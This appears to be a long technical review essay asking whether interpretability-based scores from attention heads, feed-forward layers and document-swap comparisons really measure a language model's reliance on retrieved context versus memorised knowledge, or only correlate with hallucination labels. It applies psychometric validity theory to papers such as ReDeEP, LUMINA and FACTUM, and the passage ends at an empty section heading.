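# Do internal-state scores measure a language model's use of context and memory, or only correlate with hallucination?

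## What the scores are meant to measure, and what validity requires

Researchers compute internal-state scores from the activations, attention weights or intermediate predictions a language model produces while writing an answer. A context-use score should measure how much the answer depends on the documents in the prompt, and a knowledge-use score how much it depends on what the model retained from training. Most of the evidence for these scores comes from a different task, detecting false or unsupported answers. Researchers disagree about whether success at that task shows that a score measures context or knowledge use.

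Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the prompt includes a short encyclopedia entry with the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". The model answers "Paris". It may have copied the word from the entry, or it may have relied on its training data, which contained the same fact many thousands of times. When the document and the model's memory agree, nobody can tell from the answer alone which one the model used. If the entry said "Lyon" instead, an answer of "Lyon" would suggest that the model used the entry, while "Paris" would suggest that it relied on training.

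Whether a model answers from the context or from memory matters even when the answer is right. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. The terms differ between plans and change over time. A model that recalls the correct terms from memory today will give the same answer after the company changes them, even when it is given the new document.

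### Two sources of an answer, two kinds of error

Systems of this sort use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *The HalluRAG Dataset* (Ridder and Schilling, 2024) describes how such a system indexes a collection of documents in advance, fetches passages relevant to the question and places them in the prompt. The text in the prompt is the context. Parametric knowledge is what the model can recall from its weights without that text, and it is hard to determine. Ridder and Schilling point out that the training data is often inaccessible, that a model may not have retained a fact from that data, and that further training may have contradicted the fact.

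Models still hallucinate when the prompt contains good documents, and "hallucination" has two easily confused meanings. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) separates factuality hallucination, which is false output, from faithfulness hallucination, which is output that departs from the user's instructions or the context. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of unfaithful output in which a news article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary says the regulator rejected it. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) instead calls hallucination intrinsic when the output is inconsistent with the context and extrinsic when the output can't be verified from the context. Both are faithfulness errors in the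 survey's sense.

An answer can easily be true or faithful without being both. If the entry in the prompt were about French cheese and never mentioned a capital, the answer "Paris" would be true but unfaithful. An entry that wrongly named Lyon as the capital would make "Lyon" a faithful but false answer.

Annotators identify both kinds of hallucination by comparing the answer with the context or with the world, without considering how the model produced it. If a model recalls "Paris" from training and doesn't use a supporting entry in the prompt, annotators would find neither kind of hallucination. A model can also use the context and still hallucinate. In one annotated example from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the retrieved passage recommends 3D ultrasound scans between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30. The model's answer gave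 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures, and the annotators marked a conflict. Since the wrong numbers appear in the passage, the model most likely drew on the context and garbled it, so its context use was probably high.

### The parts of a transformer that the scores read

Nearly all of these scores concern the transformer, the standard network design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B, a model common in this research). Each layer computes something and adds the result to the hidden state, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then uses those probabilities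 to select the next token.

Attention heads and feed-forward networks add information to the stream. For each new token, an attention head weights the earlier tokens and mixes in information from them, mostly from those with the largest weights. Only attention moves information from one token position to another, so the encyclopedia entry can affect the word "Paris" only through the attention heads. A feed-forward network works on a single position. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) summarises research that treats these networks as the model's store of facts. In this account, a pattern in the hidden state matches a stored key, and the network adds the associated value to the stream.

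ReDeEP's two scores treat attention heads as the channel for context and feed-forward networks as the channel for parametric knowledge. This division is only approximate. The heads have usually mixed the document into the hidden state before a feed-forward network acts, so what the network adds depends on both the document and parametric knowledge. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note that single heads respond to several unrelated kinds of feature and that attention patterns can often mislead researchers.

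The logit lens is a way of reading the stream before it reaches the end. It takes the hidden state x at some layer and applies the conversion that the model normally applies only after the last one:

LogitLens(x) = LayerNorm(x) · W

Here LayerNorm rescales the hidden state, and the unembedding matrix W turns it into one number per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns those numbers into probabilities. In the example, the lens might give "Paris" a probability of 2% at layer 10 and 90% at layer 25, and a researcher can then ask which layers raised the probability. The lens does not show where the information came from, since a late rise could reflect recall from the weights or slow processing of the entry.

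Researchers also train probes, small classifiers that predict a label from a model's hidden states. Ridder and Schilling's probe was a four-layer network that used the internal state at a sentence's last token to estimate whether the sentence was a hallucination. A successful probe shows that the state contains information associated with the label, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues list this gap between correlation and causation among the field's open problems.

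An intervention goes further than a probe because the researcher changes the input, weights or activations and observes the effect. For example, the researcher might swap the entry for an unrelated one or add noise to certain attention heads. If the probability of "Paris" then falls sharply, the altered part mattered to the answer.

### What makes a measurement valid

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests seventy years ago. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguished predictive validity from construct validity. Predictive validity is a test's correlation with a criterion, an outcome the tester cares about. An employer doesn't care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, but their scores on a block test may predict something about their job performance. Construct validity matters when the tester interprets the score as a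 measure of a quality for which no fully adequate criterion exists.

Their example transfers almost word for word. Imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn that they have failed a psychology exam. As a prediction, the coefficient is the whole story, and nobody can ask for another interpretation because nobody has offered one. Then someone announces that the test measures proneness to anxiety. Now there are rivals. Perhaps it measures academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' finances should produce a different result. To decide, the researcher needs other evidence: whether the score also tracks classmates' ratings of tenseness, and whether it is unrelated to career aims. Put hallucination in place of sweating palms and use of context in place of anxiety, and this is the position of the internal-state scores. (Strictly, Cronbach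 and Meehl kept "predictive" for outcomes that come later and called a correlation with a simultaneous criterion "concurrent". A hallucination label belongs to the same answer as the score, but the looser use of "predictive" does no harm.)

A thermometer has predictive validity if its reading at dusk forecasts whether a pond will freeze overnight. A barometer may have some predictive validity too, because clear, cold winter nights often come with high pressure, but it doesn't measure temperature. A thermometer has convergent validity if it agrees with an instrument that works on another principle, such as the electrical resistance of a wire. It has discriminant validity if its reading stays the same when something else changes and the temperature does not. The air thermoscopes of the early seventeenth century lacked discriminant validity because their tubes were open to the atmosphere, so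 the level moved with air pressure as well as with heat. For a context-use score, the convergent check might be whether it agrees with how much the answer changes when someone removes the document. The discriminant check would be whether the score stays the same when only the model's uncertainty changes.

Cronbach and Meehl's thermometer example favours the scores. People first trusted mercury because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, a poor criterion that the instrument later replaced. Perhaps hallucination can likewise serve as a crude first check that a good score will later replace. But the thermometer needed more than agreement with touch. Different observers got the same readings, melting points were nearly constant from sample to sample, and kinetic theory eventually explained why mercury expands with heat.

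In a rival account, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's outcomes. They want researchers to study how the attribute affects the score instead of relying on the attribute's relations with other attributes. On this account, a context-use score is valid if dependence on the context is a real property of the model's processing and changes in that dependence change the score. A correlation with hallucination does not show whether either condition holds.

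In *Valid for What?*, Larroulet Philippi (2021) points out that the causal account doesn't specify how much of the variation in scores the attribute must cause. If it must cause all of the variation, even the best intelligence test is invalid, because mood and motivation also affect the results. If it need only cause some, the standard rules out very little, since any good measure of a distant effect would also count as a measure of its cause. For example, if neglecting the document makes hallucination more likely, a perfect hallucination detector would count as a measure of context use. The weaker standard therefore can't distinguish measuring context use from correlating with hallucination. Larroulet Philippi concludes that no standard holds for every purpose. That seems right for these scores, because someone comparing average reliance on context across a thousand answers can tolerate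 noise that would make a verdict on a single answer unreliable.

The two accounts require different evidence. Cronbach and Meehl ask for a network of predictions that the score could fail. Each successful prediction makes the interpretation more credible, but none proves it. Borsboom and colleagues ask for evidence of the causal path from the attribute to the score. Researchers can look for this path in a language model by opening the system and altering its parts, which they can't do with a person.

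### RAGTruth and HalluRAG

Most claims about these scores are based on two datasets. For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues collected 17,790 responses from six models to 2,965 inputs. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, described restaurants and bars from structured data and customer reviews, and summarised news. Two annotators independently marked the exact words in each response that conflicted with the context or had no basis in it, and responses on which they differed considerably got a third review. The annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. About 43% of responses contained at least one hallucination, but the rate was 69% for the business descriptions and 29% for the questions, so a score that varies only with the type of task will look informative when the tasks are pooled. The models date from 2023, and outsiders can read the internal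 states of only the four with public weights, which are three sizes of Llama 2 and one Mistral model.

RAGTruth's labels record faithfulness to the context. Niu and colleagues counted content absent from the context as hallucination even when it might be true, and tagged such cases separately. These cases make up 1,928 of the 14,289 marked spans overall, and 846 of 2,927 (29%) in question answering. They are useful for studying knowledge use because they are good candidates for correct recall from the weights, although the tag means only that the content may be true. Unmarked text is less reliably faithful than the agreement figures suggest. Yu and colleagues report that a second annotation of 408 responses, released as RAGTruth++, raised the number of hallucinated spans from 86 to 865. Errors on that scale make any comparison between "hallucinated" and "clean" answers less reliable.

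HalluRAG controls more tightly for what the model could have known. Ridder and Schilling collected Wikipedia sentences whose references all postdate February 22, 2024, after the models' training, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a question about each. Every question appears in two prompts, one with the passage that answers it and one with unrelated text. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral then produced 19,731 usable sentences. GPT-4o labelled each sentence as hallucinated or not, using four yes-or-no judgements such as whether it conflicted with the passage. On 274 sentences that people had also labelled, GPT-4o agreed with them 97.8% of the time. The labels cover whole sentences, so *CORTEX* (2026), a token-level detector, treats every token of a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated.

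The facts in HalluRAG are too recent to be in the model's weights, so a correct and specific answer almost certainly came from the passage. This brings the dataset closer than RAGTruth to recording where each answer came from. But it has no questions like the "Paris" case, where the model could both read the answer and recall it.

Both datasets contain errors that models made without being asked to, which is a strength. Chen and colleagues found that a fine-tuned classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 99.6% on a benchmark whose hallucinations a model had written on request, but only 66 to 69% on RAGTruth and their own collection of natural errors.

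Using natural errors does not guarantee that a detector measures what its designers intended, as Ridder and Schilling's own probes show. On balanced data, where guessing gives 50%, the Mistral probes reached 67 to 75%. Trained and tested only on questions with unrelated text, they reached almost 100%. Ridder and Schilling explain that the probe mainly has to detect whether the model replied "I don't know" in these cases. On questions with the right passage, accuracy was about 70%. Probes trained on HalluRAG also generalised poorly to RAGTruth, scoring 55 to 57% for Mistral and 50 to 53% for Llama-2-7B.

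### The dispute

The disagreement arises because neither dataset labels whether the model took its answer from the context or from its weights. Sun and colleagues showed that their scores differ between hallucinated and sound answers, and they describe the scores as "intuitive proxies" for the use of context and knowledge. In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) object that such work tied the scores to hallucination without checking that they reflect use, and they offer new scores with statistical tests meant to check this. The objection holds even if LUMINA's own scores fail to meet it. Detectors are usually graded by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random sound one, where guessing gives 0.5. If a model tends to be less certain when it hallucinates, a score that measured only uncertainty would get a high AUROC but would not show whether "Paris"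 came from the encyclopedia entry or from training.

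## The view that attention heads and feed-forward layers reveal the source

The argument that a model's parts reveal an answer's source starts from the division of labour described above, in which attention heads bring in the document and feed-forward networks store facts. If information from the document and from the weights reaches the residual stream through different parts, a researcher can measure each part separately. Sun and colleagues built two such measures, and several later papers reuse or modify them.

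Sun and colleagues objected that earlier detectors did not separate the two sources. A probe reads a hidden state that already combines the document with whatever the weights added. A method that compares the answer with the document leaves out what the weights contributed, and a method based on token probabilities or repeated sampling combines everything that affects the output. They wanted a separate number for each source, and a regression containing both, so that they could estimate the effect of each with the other held fixed.

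Sun and colleagues give two examples. Asked how many grams of lunar samples the Chang'e 6 mission brought back, a Llama 2 model gave the document's figure of 1,935.3, although the figure from its memory was 1,731. In the second example, the ultrasound answer from RAGTruth, the model gave 20 to 32 weeks as the time for the best pictures. Sun and colleagues report that the range from its memory was 24 to 32 weeks, and they present the case as a conflict between document and memory that ended in a hallucination. But the answer repeats a range from the passage rather than the one from memory, so a misreading of the document explains it at least as well.

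### The External Context Score

The context-use score has one value for each attention head and each token of the answer. To compute it, Sun and colleagues first take the attention weights that the head gives to the tokens of the retrieved document and keep the top 10%. Next they take the hidden states of those tokens at the last layer and average them into a single vector, e. Finally they compute the cosine similarity between e and x, the last-layer state of the current token:

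ECS = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Hidden states in Llama-2-7B have 4,096 numbers, but this example uses two. If the head picks two document tokens with states (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their average is (0.9, 0.3). A current token with state (1, 0) then scores 0.95, and one with state (0, 1) scores 0.32. Averaging these scores over the tokens of an answer gives one number per head, or 1,024 for Llama-2-7B.

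Sun and colleagues designed the score to catch two failures. An attention head may attend to the wrong passage, or it may attend to the right one while the model loses the information before the output. Either failure should leave the final state unlike the passage needed for the answer.

A second version of the method works on chunks of text and takes less computation. It uses attention weights to pick the document chunk that best matches each chunk of the answer, and a separate embedding model, BGE, to rate how similar the two are. The language model's internal states therefore only determine which passage is compared. The similarity score comes from BGE, which has no access to how the answer was generated.

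### The Parametric Knowledge Score

The knowledge-use score has one value for each feed-forward layer and each token. Sun and colleagues apply the logit lens to the residual stream just before the layer and again just after it, which gives two probability distributions over the next token, P and Q. They treat the difference between the two as the knowledge that the layer added, and measure it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

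JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Suppose only "Paris" and "Lyon" are possible. Before the layer, the lens gives them 0.5 each, and after it, 0.9 and 0.1. The midpoint M is 0.7 and 0.3. The first sum is 0.087 and the second is 0.116, so the score, which is their average, is about 0.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A layer that changes nothing scores 0, and the maximum is ln 2, about 0.69.

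The hallucination detector adds up the knowledge scores of selected layers and subtracts the weighted context scores of selected heads. A high total should mean that the model relied on its weights and made little use of the document.

### The evidence from Llama-2-7B

Sun and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-2-7B with RAGTruth's training data. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the average context score was higher for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones. In the later feed-forward layers, the average knowledge score was higher for hallucinated answers.

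The near-unanimous agreement among heads provides less evidence than it seems to, because their scores are not independent. Every head's score for a given token uses the same final state x, and the heads differ only in which document tokens they select. If an answer drifts away from the passage, x drifts too, and almost all the scores fall together.

The link to copying is better evidence. A copying head raises the probability of the tokens it attends to, and researchers can identify such heads from the weights alone, without prompts or hallucination labels. They multiply the matrices that lead from an attended token through the head to the output vocabulary, then check whether the product has mostly positive eigenvalues. This takes a lot of computation for a large model, so Sun and colleagues estimated the answer from the matrix's trace and a bound on where its eigenvalues can lie. Across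 heads, this copying score correlated 0.41 with the gap in context score between truthful and hallucinated answers, and 0.46 with how closely the head's context score tracked truthfulness. So the heads whose context scores best distinguish truthful from hallucinated answers tend to be copying heads. But copying accounts for only about 17% and 21% of the variation between heads on these two measures (the squared correlations).

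Sun and colleagues also checked where the document's information gets lost. For each hallucinated span, they found the part of the document with the most attention and asked GPT-4o whether it contained the information that the span contradicted. It did in 77.5% of cases. They then took truthful answers to the same questions from other models and checked whether the attended text contained information found in those answers, which it did in 65.2% of cases. They conclude that heads usually attend to the right passage and that the model loses the information later, perhaps because other heads suppress copying. This counts against using attention alone to measure context use, since the heads attended to the right passage during most of the errors. The context score must therefore rely mostly on the cosine to separate good answers from bad.

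Sun and colleagues then ran two interventions. In one, they replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random noise, which destroys any meaningful pattern of attention. As controls, they did the same to the nearest other heads in the same layers. In the other, they multiplied the output of five later feed-forward layers by ten and compared the effect with that of boosting neighbouring layers. They measured the loss on truthful answers, which rises as the model gives the words of those answers lower probability. Both interventions raised the loss significantly more than their controls did. The matched controls make it less likely that the position of the chosen heads and layers explains the result.

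An experiment that removed whole feed-forward layers comes closer to measuring reliance, because its outcome was the model's bias towards its remembered answers. On questions from HotpotQA, removing the feed-forward network in layer 16 lowered the bias from 1.44% to −1.61%. On SQuAD, the same removal lowered it from 5.10% to 2.18%, and removing the last layer's network instead lowered it to 1.24%. Removing the first layer's network had less effect, though it still lowered the bias on SQuAD to 3.30%. These results support the idea that middle and late feed-forward layers contribute to recall. They don't directly test the Parametric Knowledge Score, which was not used to measure the outcome.

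Sun and colleagues also used their account to design a method for reducing hallucinations, Add Attention Reduce FFN (AARF). When the detector's total for a token passes a threshold, AARF multiplies the output of the copying heads by a number above 1 and that of the selected feed-forward layers by a number below 1. On RAGTruth, with multipliers of 5 and 0.2 for Llama-2-7B, GPT-4o judged the AARF answer more truthful than the model's ordinary answer in 155 of 450 cases and less truthful in 110, with 185 ties. This modest gain fits the account, but it would be stronger evidence for the scores if AARF also beat the same reweighting applied to randomly chosen tokens.

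### From a part of the model to a source

This makes it plausible that copying heads help a model follow its documents and that some feed-forward layers make it rely more on memory. But the formulas for the two scores give several reasons to doubt that they measure those contributions.

The context score can be high whether the model copied a sentence from the prompt or recalled it from training. If the model recalls "Paris is the capital of France" while the encyclopedia entry in the prompt contains the same sentence, the final states over the answer will resemble those over the entry because the words are the same, so the cosine will be high. Selecting the top 10% of document tokens doesn't solve this, since the selection depends on rank. A head that gives the document almost no attention still has a top 10%, and those tokens count as much as they would if they received all of the head's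 attention.

The score tracks how closely the answer resembles the part of the document the model attends to most. RAGTruth's annotators also compared the answer with the document when they looked for hallucinations, so the score should correlate with their labels even if it contained no information about where the answer's words came from.

The knowledge score has a similar problem. Suppose an attention head has already brought in "Paris" from the entry, and the stream gives "Paris" and "Lyon" a probability of 0.5 each. The next feed-forward layer then raises "Paris" to 0.9. The score is 0.10 nats whether the layer supplied a stored fact or finished processing a word from the document. It would also be 0.10 nats if the layer had raised "Lyon" to 0.9 instead, because the divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction.

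The score also depends on how uncertain the model was before the layer acted. Raising the probability of "Paris" from 0.5 to 0.9 takes a change of about 2.2 in the raw numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities. A slightly larger change, 2.3, raises it from 0.99 to 0.999, but the score is then only about 0.002 nats, nearly fifty times smaller than for the first change. So a layer could add as much stored knowledge to an answer the model was already sure of and barely affect the score. If a model tends to be less certain when it hallucinates, its knowledge scores will rise during hallucinations even when it recalls no more than usual.

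Sun and colleagues asked the model questions without the documents and had GPT-4o pick out those the model could answer from memory. Truthful answers to these questions had higher context scores and lower knowledge scores than hallucinated answers. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that a model that knows the answer still uses the document well and adds less from its weights. It could equally mean that the model settles on an answer early when the document and its memory agree, so later layers have little to change. Comparing these truthful answers with ones the model could not have recalled would help distinguish the two explanations.

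Part of the argument also depends on how the components are named. Sun and colleagues define "Knowledge FFNs" as the later feed-forward layers whose scores correlate strongly with hallucination. They chose these layers for that correlation, not for storing facts, so finding that hallucinated answers have high scores in "Knowledge FFNs" partly repeats the definition. The group can also include nearly every layer. For token-level detection on RAGTruth, the best settings used 10 of 32 layers in Llama-2-7B and 30 of 32 in Llama-3-8B.

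The interventions show that parts of the model affect its output, but not that the scores measure its use of context or memory. Scrambling the copying heads made truthful answers less likely, which is good evidence that those heads matter. But the experiments tested neither score directly. Sun and colleagues chose the heads by their weights and used the knowledge score only to choose layers. To validate a score, an experimenter would have to change how much the model relies on a source and check whether the score changes accordingly. The tenfold boost also doesn't isolate stored knowledge, because it amplifies everything a layer writes to the residual stream, including any processing of the document.

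Putting both scores into one regression has the same weakness. The regression can hold parametric knowledge fixed only to the extent that the knowledge score measures it. If both scores partly reflect uncertainty, or how closely the answer resembles the document, adjusting one for the other does not separate the use of context from the use of memory.

Sun and colleagues anticipate some of this. They concede that the metrics "may not be exact due to the complexity of LLMs" and defend them as intuitive proxies that agree with earlier research on what heads and feed-forward layers do. That is a reasonable defence of a detector, which only has to identify hallucinations. It is weaker support for their conclusions, such as that models use the context less when they hallucinate, because those require the metrics to measure use of the context. Agreement with earlier research on heads and layers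 doesn't show that a particular formula applied to them isolates a source.

### Successors that change the meters

Later researchers have mostly kept the two-channel account and changed the formulas. Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, objects that token-level scores change with wording, so two answers with the same meaning can get hallucination scores that differ by more than 50%. To address this, Wang uses semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. To compute it directly, a researcher samples many answers, groups those that imply each other, and takes the entropy of the groups. Ten answers that all name Paris give an entropy of zero, however they are worded, while five for Paris and five for Lyon give 0.69. Since sampling is slow, Wang trains probes that estimate semantic entropy from a single hidden state.

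Wang's context score compares the probe's uncertainty estimate for the current token with its estimates for the attended document tokens. His knowledge score is the absolute difference between the estimates before and after a feed-forward layer. Wang reports accuracy gains of 3 to 10% over the original scores. But the new scores are harder to defend as measures of reliance, because they consist of estimated uncertainty, and a context-use score should stay the same when only the model's uncertainty changes. They may well be better at finding hallucinations for the same reason.

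In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the original scores on a different model, Qwen3-0.6b (0.6 billion parameters), and a different subject, questions about company financial reports. They used the chunk version of the context score. The broad pattern held, with every head's context score higher for truthful answers and later feed-forward layers scoring higher for hallucinated ones. But they found no correlation between a head's context score and its tendency to copy. Their estimate of copying takes less computation than the one Sun and colleagues used, so this is not an exact replication. Still, the result poses a difficulty for the two-channel view, which uses copying heads to explain why a low context score goes with hallucination. Here the association appeared in every head, however much it copied. All the heads' scores depend on the similarity of the two texts,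 which would produce the association even without copying.

Tan and colleagues responded by dropping the selection of copying heads. They started with all 476 scores, one for each of the 448 heads and 28 layers, and used feature selection to reduce them to 341 for a classifier. They also used the small model's states to score answers written by GPT-4.1 mini. A classifier of this kind can exploit any pattern that correlates with the hallucination label, so its success is even weaker evidence that a particular score measures a particular source.

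### A failure of coordination

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) challenge the explanation that hallucination comes from relying too much on memory. They study what they call citation hallucinations. For example, a model may correctly write that the standard adult dose of a drug is 100 mg but then attach "[Source: 2]", although the figure comes from document 1 and document 2 gives 10 mg. They examine the model's state at the digit in the citation.

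They make two criticisms of the original scores. The first is that the context score covers the whole prompt, including instructions and the first token, which often receives surplus attention (an "attention sink"). Sun and colleagues' published formula selects only from the retrieved document, so this criticism would apply to how people run the score rather than to its definition. The second criticism is that the logit lens is an unreliable guide to what the residual stream contains at intermediate layers, and this does apply to the definition of the knowledge score.

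Dassen and colleagues replace the two scores with four. Contextual alignment is again a cosine between the current token and the document, but it weights each document token by the attention it receives. The second score measures how much attention goes to the first token, which they think helps the model combine what it has read. Parametric force is the length of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, so it doesn't require the logit lens. Pathway alignment is the cosine between what attention adds and what the feed-forward layer adds. It is near 1 if the two point in the same direction, near 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they oppose each other.

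Dassen and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on long reports written from up to 15 documents. Another model labelled 301 citations from the smaller model and 572 from the larger as correct or hallucinated, in fair agreement with human assessors. Correct citations had higher parametric force in both models. If that score measures recall, more recall went with fewer errors, the opposite of what one would expect from Sun and colleagues' account. Dassen and colleagues conclude that strong recall helps when it works together with attention, and that citation errors occur when this coordination breaks down.

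They add that the form of good coordination changes with scale. In the 3B model, correct citations had higher pathway alignment, as if the two pathways reinforced each other. In the 8B model, with the best of three classifiers, correct citations had lower alignment, as if each pathway contributed something different. This second finding is fragile, because with the other two classifiers, correct citations had higher alignment, as in the 3B model. The comparison also involves only two models, and it used all of the 3B model's heads and layers but only the quarter of the 8B model's that correlated best with the labels, so size is only one of several possible explanations for the difference.

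The finding about parametric force is better supported, but the name assumes that the feed-forward layers are drawing on knowledge stored in the weights. When the model writes the digit in "[Source: 1]", its weights can't contain the fact that the dosage document is number 1, because whoever built the prompt chose the order of the documents. The feed-forward layers might be recalling the dose, matching the claim to the document, or formatting the citation. A large update at that token doesn't show which of these they are doing.

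The two papers measure feed-forward activity differently and study different errors, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together, they show that more feed-forward activity can go with either worse or better answers. It would therefore be unwise to infer how much a model relied on memory just because a feed-forward score predicts some kind of hallucination.

### From detector to measure of reliance

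The scores also have a use besides detecting hallucinations. *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to prune connections between language-model agents that pass messages to one another. It treats the External Context Score as a measure of how much an agent depends on another's message, and the Parametric Knowledge Score as a measure of how much it depends on its own weights.

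Before doing so, they ran a calibration that is more informative than another hallucination benchmark because they varied the context deliberately. They asked Qwen2.5-32B each of 1,513 questions about the relatives of public figures, such as who Kate Mara's father is, with four different contexts: an unrelated paragraph, a short biography that omits the family, a sentence giving the relation in reverse (that Kate Mara is Timothy Christopher Mara's child), and a sentence stating the answer. The context score rose along this sequence (rank correlation 0.86), while the knowledge score fell much less consistently (−0.31).

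A valid pair of scores would behave this way, so the result deserves some weight. But the context score also rose sharply from the unrelated paragraph to the biography, though neither can answer the question. A biography of Kate Mara resembles an answer about Kate Mara, so a score that tracked only resemblance would rise there too. Resemblance could also explain the result of the test with several agents. An agent judging a mathematics question had higher context scores for the mathematics expert's message than for the others, but experts from other fields had instructions to write something irrelevant.

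Simpler signals did better on the same questions. Attention adjusted for context length had a correlation of 0.92 with the sequence, against 0.86 for the context score. The entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of general uncertainty, had a correlation of 0.49 in the expected direction, against 0.29 for the knowledge score. If the knowledge score isolated the contribution of the weights, one would hope it followed the change in context at least as well as entropy does.

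A smaller experiment removed evidence instead of adding it. In a system that answers questions using web searches and files, removing the search results raised the knowledge score of the agent that wrote the final answer in 41 of 52 cases. Removing the evidence with high context scores cut the number of correct answers from 11 to 8, while removing the low-scoring evidence did not reduce it. This is the right kind of test because it checks whether the score identifies text that the answer depended on. But the drop was only three questions, and the cut-off was near the 40th percentile, so removing the high-scoring evidence also meant removing more evidence.

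Chen and colleagues describe their reading of the scores as heuristic, with no causal guarantee, and warn that a high context score can reflect reliance on incorrect evidence. Yet their pruning method still rewards or penalises connections as though the scores measured dependence. An agent could get a high context score for a neighbour's message it didn't need if it reached the same conclusion independently and worded it similarly.

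## The view that a score earns its name by making testable predictions

Sun and colleagues started from parts of the model, whereas Yeh and colleagues started LUMINA by defining what it would mean for an answer to depend on a document. They then wrote a formula for that dependence and worked out what else should be true if the formula were right. Four such predictions held in all four models they tested, including that answers written with documents have higher context scores than answers written without them. Yeh and colleagues write that "If the proposed score passes all tests, the score reflects the corresponding utilization," but Cronbach and Meehl would have said only that the interpretation had become more credible.

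LUMINA also avoids the circularity in how Sun and colleagues chose their heads and layers. It uses the output layer for one score and all the layers below it for the other, so hallucination labels can't influence the scores through the choice of heads or layers.

### Swapping the document

To compute the context-use score, Yeh and colleagues give the model the question, the retrieved document and the answer so far, and record its next-token probability distribution, P. They then replace the document with an unrelated one from another item in the dataset, keep everything else the same, and record the distribution again as Q. If the model relied on the document, P and Q should differ.

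They measure the difference with the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²), which takes account of how similar the possible tokens are. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in the model, and a function called a kernel rates the similarity of two tokens u and v from the angle between their embeddings:

k(u, v) = ½ (1 + cos(u, v))

MMD² = Σ P(u)P(v)k(u, v) + Σ Q(u)Q(v)k(u, v) − 2 Σ P(u)Q(v)k(u, v)

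The sums run over all pairs of tokens, although in practice Yeh and colleagues include only the 100 most likely.

Suppose again that only "Paris" and "Lyon" are possible, and that their embeddings are at right angles. The kernel is then 1 for a token paired with itself and 0.5 for the two different tokens. With the encyclopedia entry in the prompt, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1. With an unrelated document, it gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The three sums are 0.91, 0.84 and 0.63, so the score is 0.91 + 0.84 − 2 × 0.63 = 0.49.

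If the two embeddings had a cosine of 0.6 instead of 0, the same shift in probability would score only about 0.20. With this kernel, and with every embedding scaled to length 1, the score equals half the squared distance between the average embedding under P and the average under Q. A switch between near-synonyms therefore scores low, which is appropriate for a measure of changes in meaning. But a wrong year is a typical hallucination, and a switch from 1979 to 1980 may also score low if the two years have similar embeddings.

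This score is computed by changing the input and comparing only the model's outputs. LUMINA's other score does use internal states. Comparing outputs avoids the main weakness of Sun and colleagues' context score, which can be high simply because an answer resembles the document. With this comparison, an answer that the model would have written anyway scores near zero. However, the score is also near zero if the model took "Paris" from the entry but would otherwise have recalled it.

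The score also depends on a token's position in the answer, because the earlier words stay fixed when the document is swapped. If a document supplies the name "Wole Soyinka", swapping it may change the probability of "Wole" a lot, but once "Wole" is in the answer, the model will probably continue with "Soyinka" whichever document it has. The surname then gets a low context score, even though it came from the document as much as the first name did. LUMINA averages over all the tokens in an answer, so long names and stock phrases will lower the average.

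An unrelated document is also not a neutral baseline. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which six models disregarded answers they knew in over 60% of cases once the prompt contained a passage, even an irrelevant one. A model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* may fail to do so after a passage about medieval poetry. If the random document has this effect, P and Q will differ sharply even if the model would have given the same answer with no document. The score would then partly measure how far the random document suppressed the model's memory. Yeh and colleagues repeated their experiment with five random documents, and detection performance had a standard deviation below 0.0025. The choice of random document therefore hardly matters, but all five could suppress recall in the same way. Comparing against an empty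 context would help show how much of the score comes from this suppression.

Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, ran one of the few tests of LUMINA's context score that do not use hallucination labels. They deleted either a sentence that annotators had marked as supporting the answer or an unmarked sentence of equal length from the same paragraph. Among pairs where neither deletion changed the model's answer, an adapted version of the score was higher for the supporting sentence in 66.7% of cases, where chance is 50%. The figure was 70.3% for the Jensen-Shannon divergence and 82.7% for Lei and Liu's own measure, which compares the pattern of log-probabilities across the whole vocabulary. Their measure did about as well without the 1,000 most likely tokens. They conclude that LUMINA's score misses much of the effect because it covers only the top 100 tokens.

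The result gives the score some support, because the score responded to evidence and not just to the amount of text removed. It also suggests the score is rather insensitive when the answer stays the same. The comparison is limited because Lei and Liu's adaptation reads only the first token of the answer and compares the original passage with an edited one, not a random one. Also, a sentence can support an answer without the model having used it.

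### Measuring how late a prediction settles

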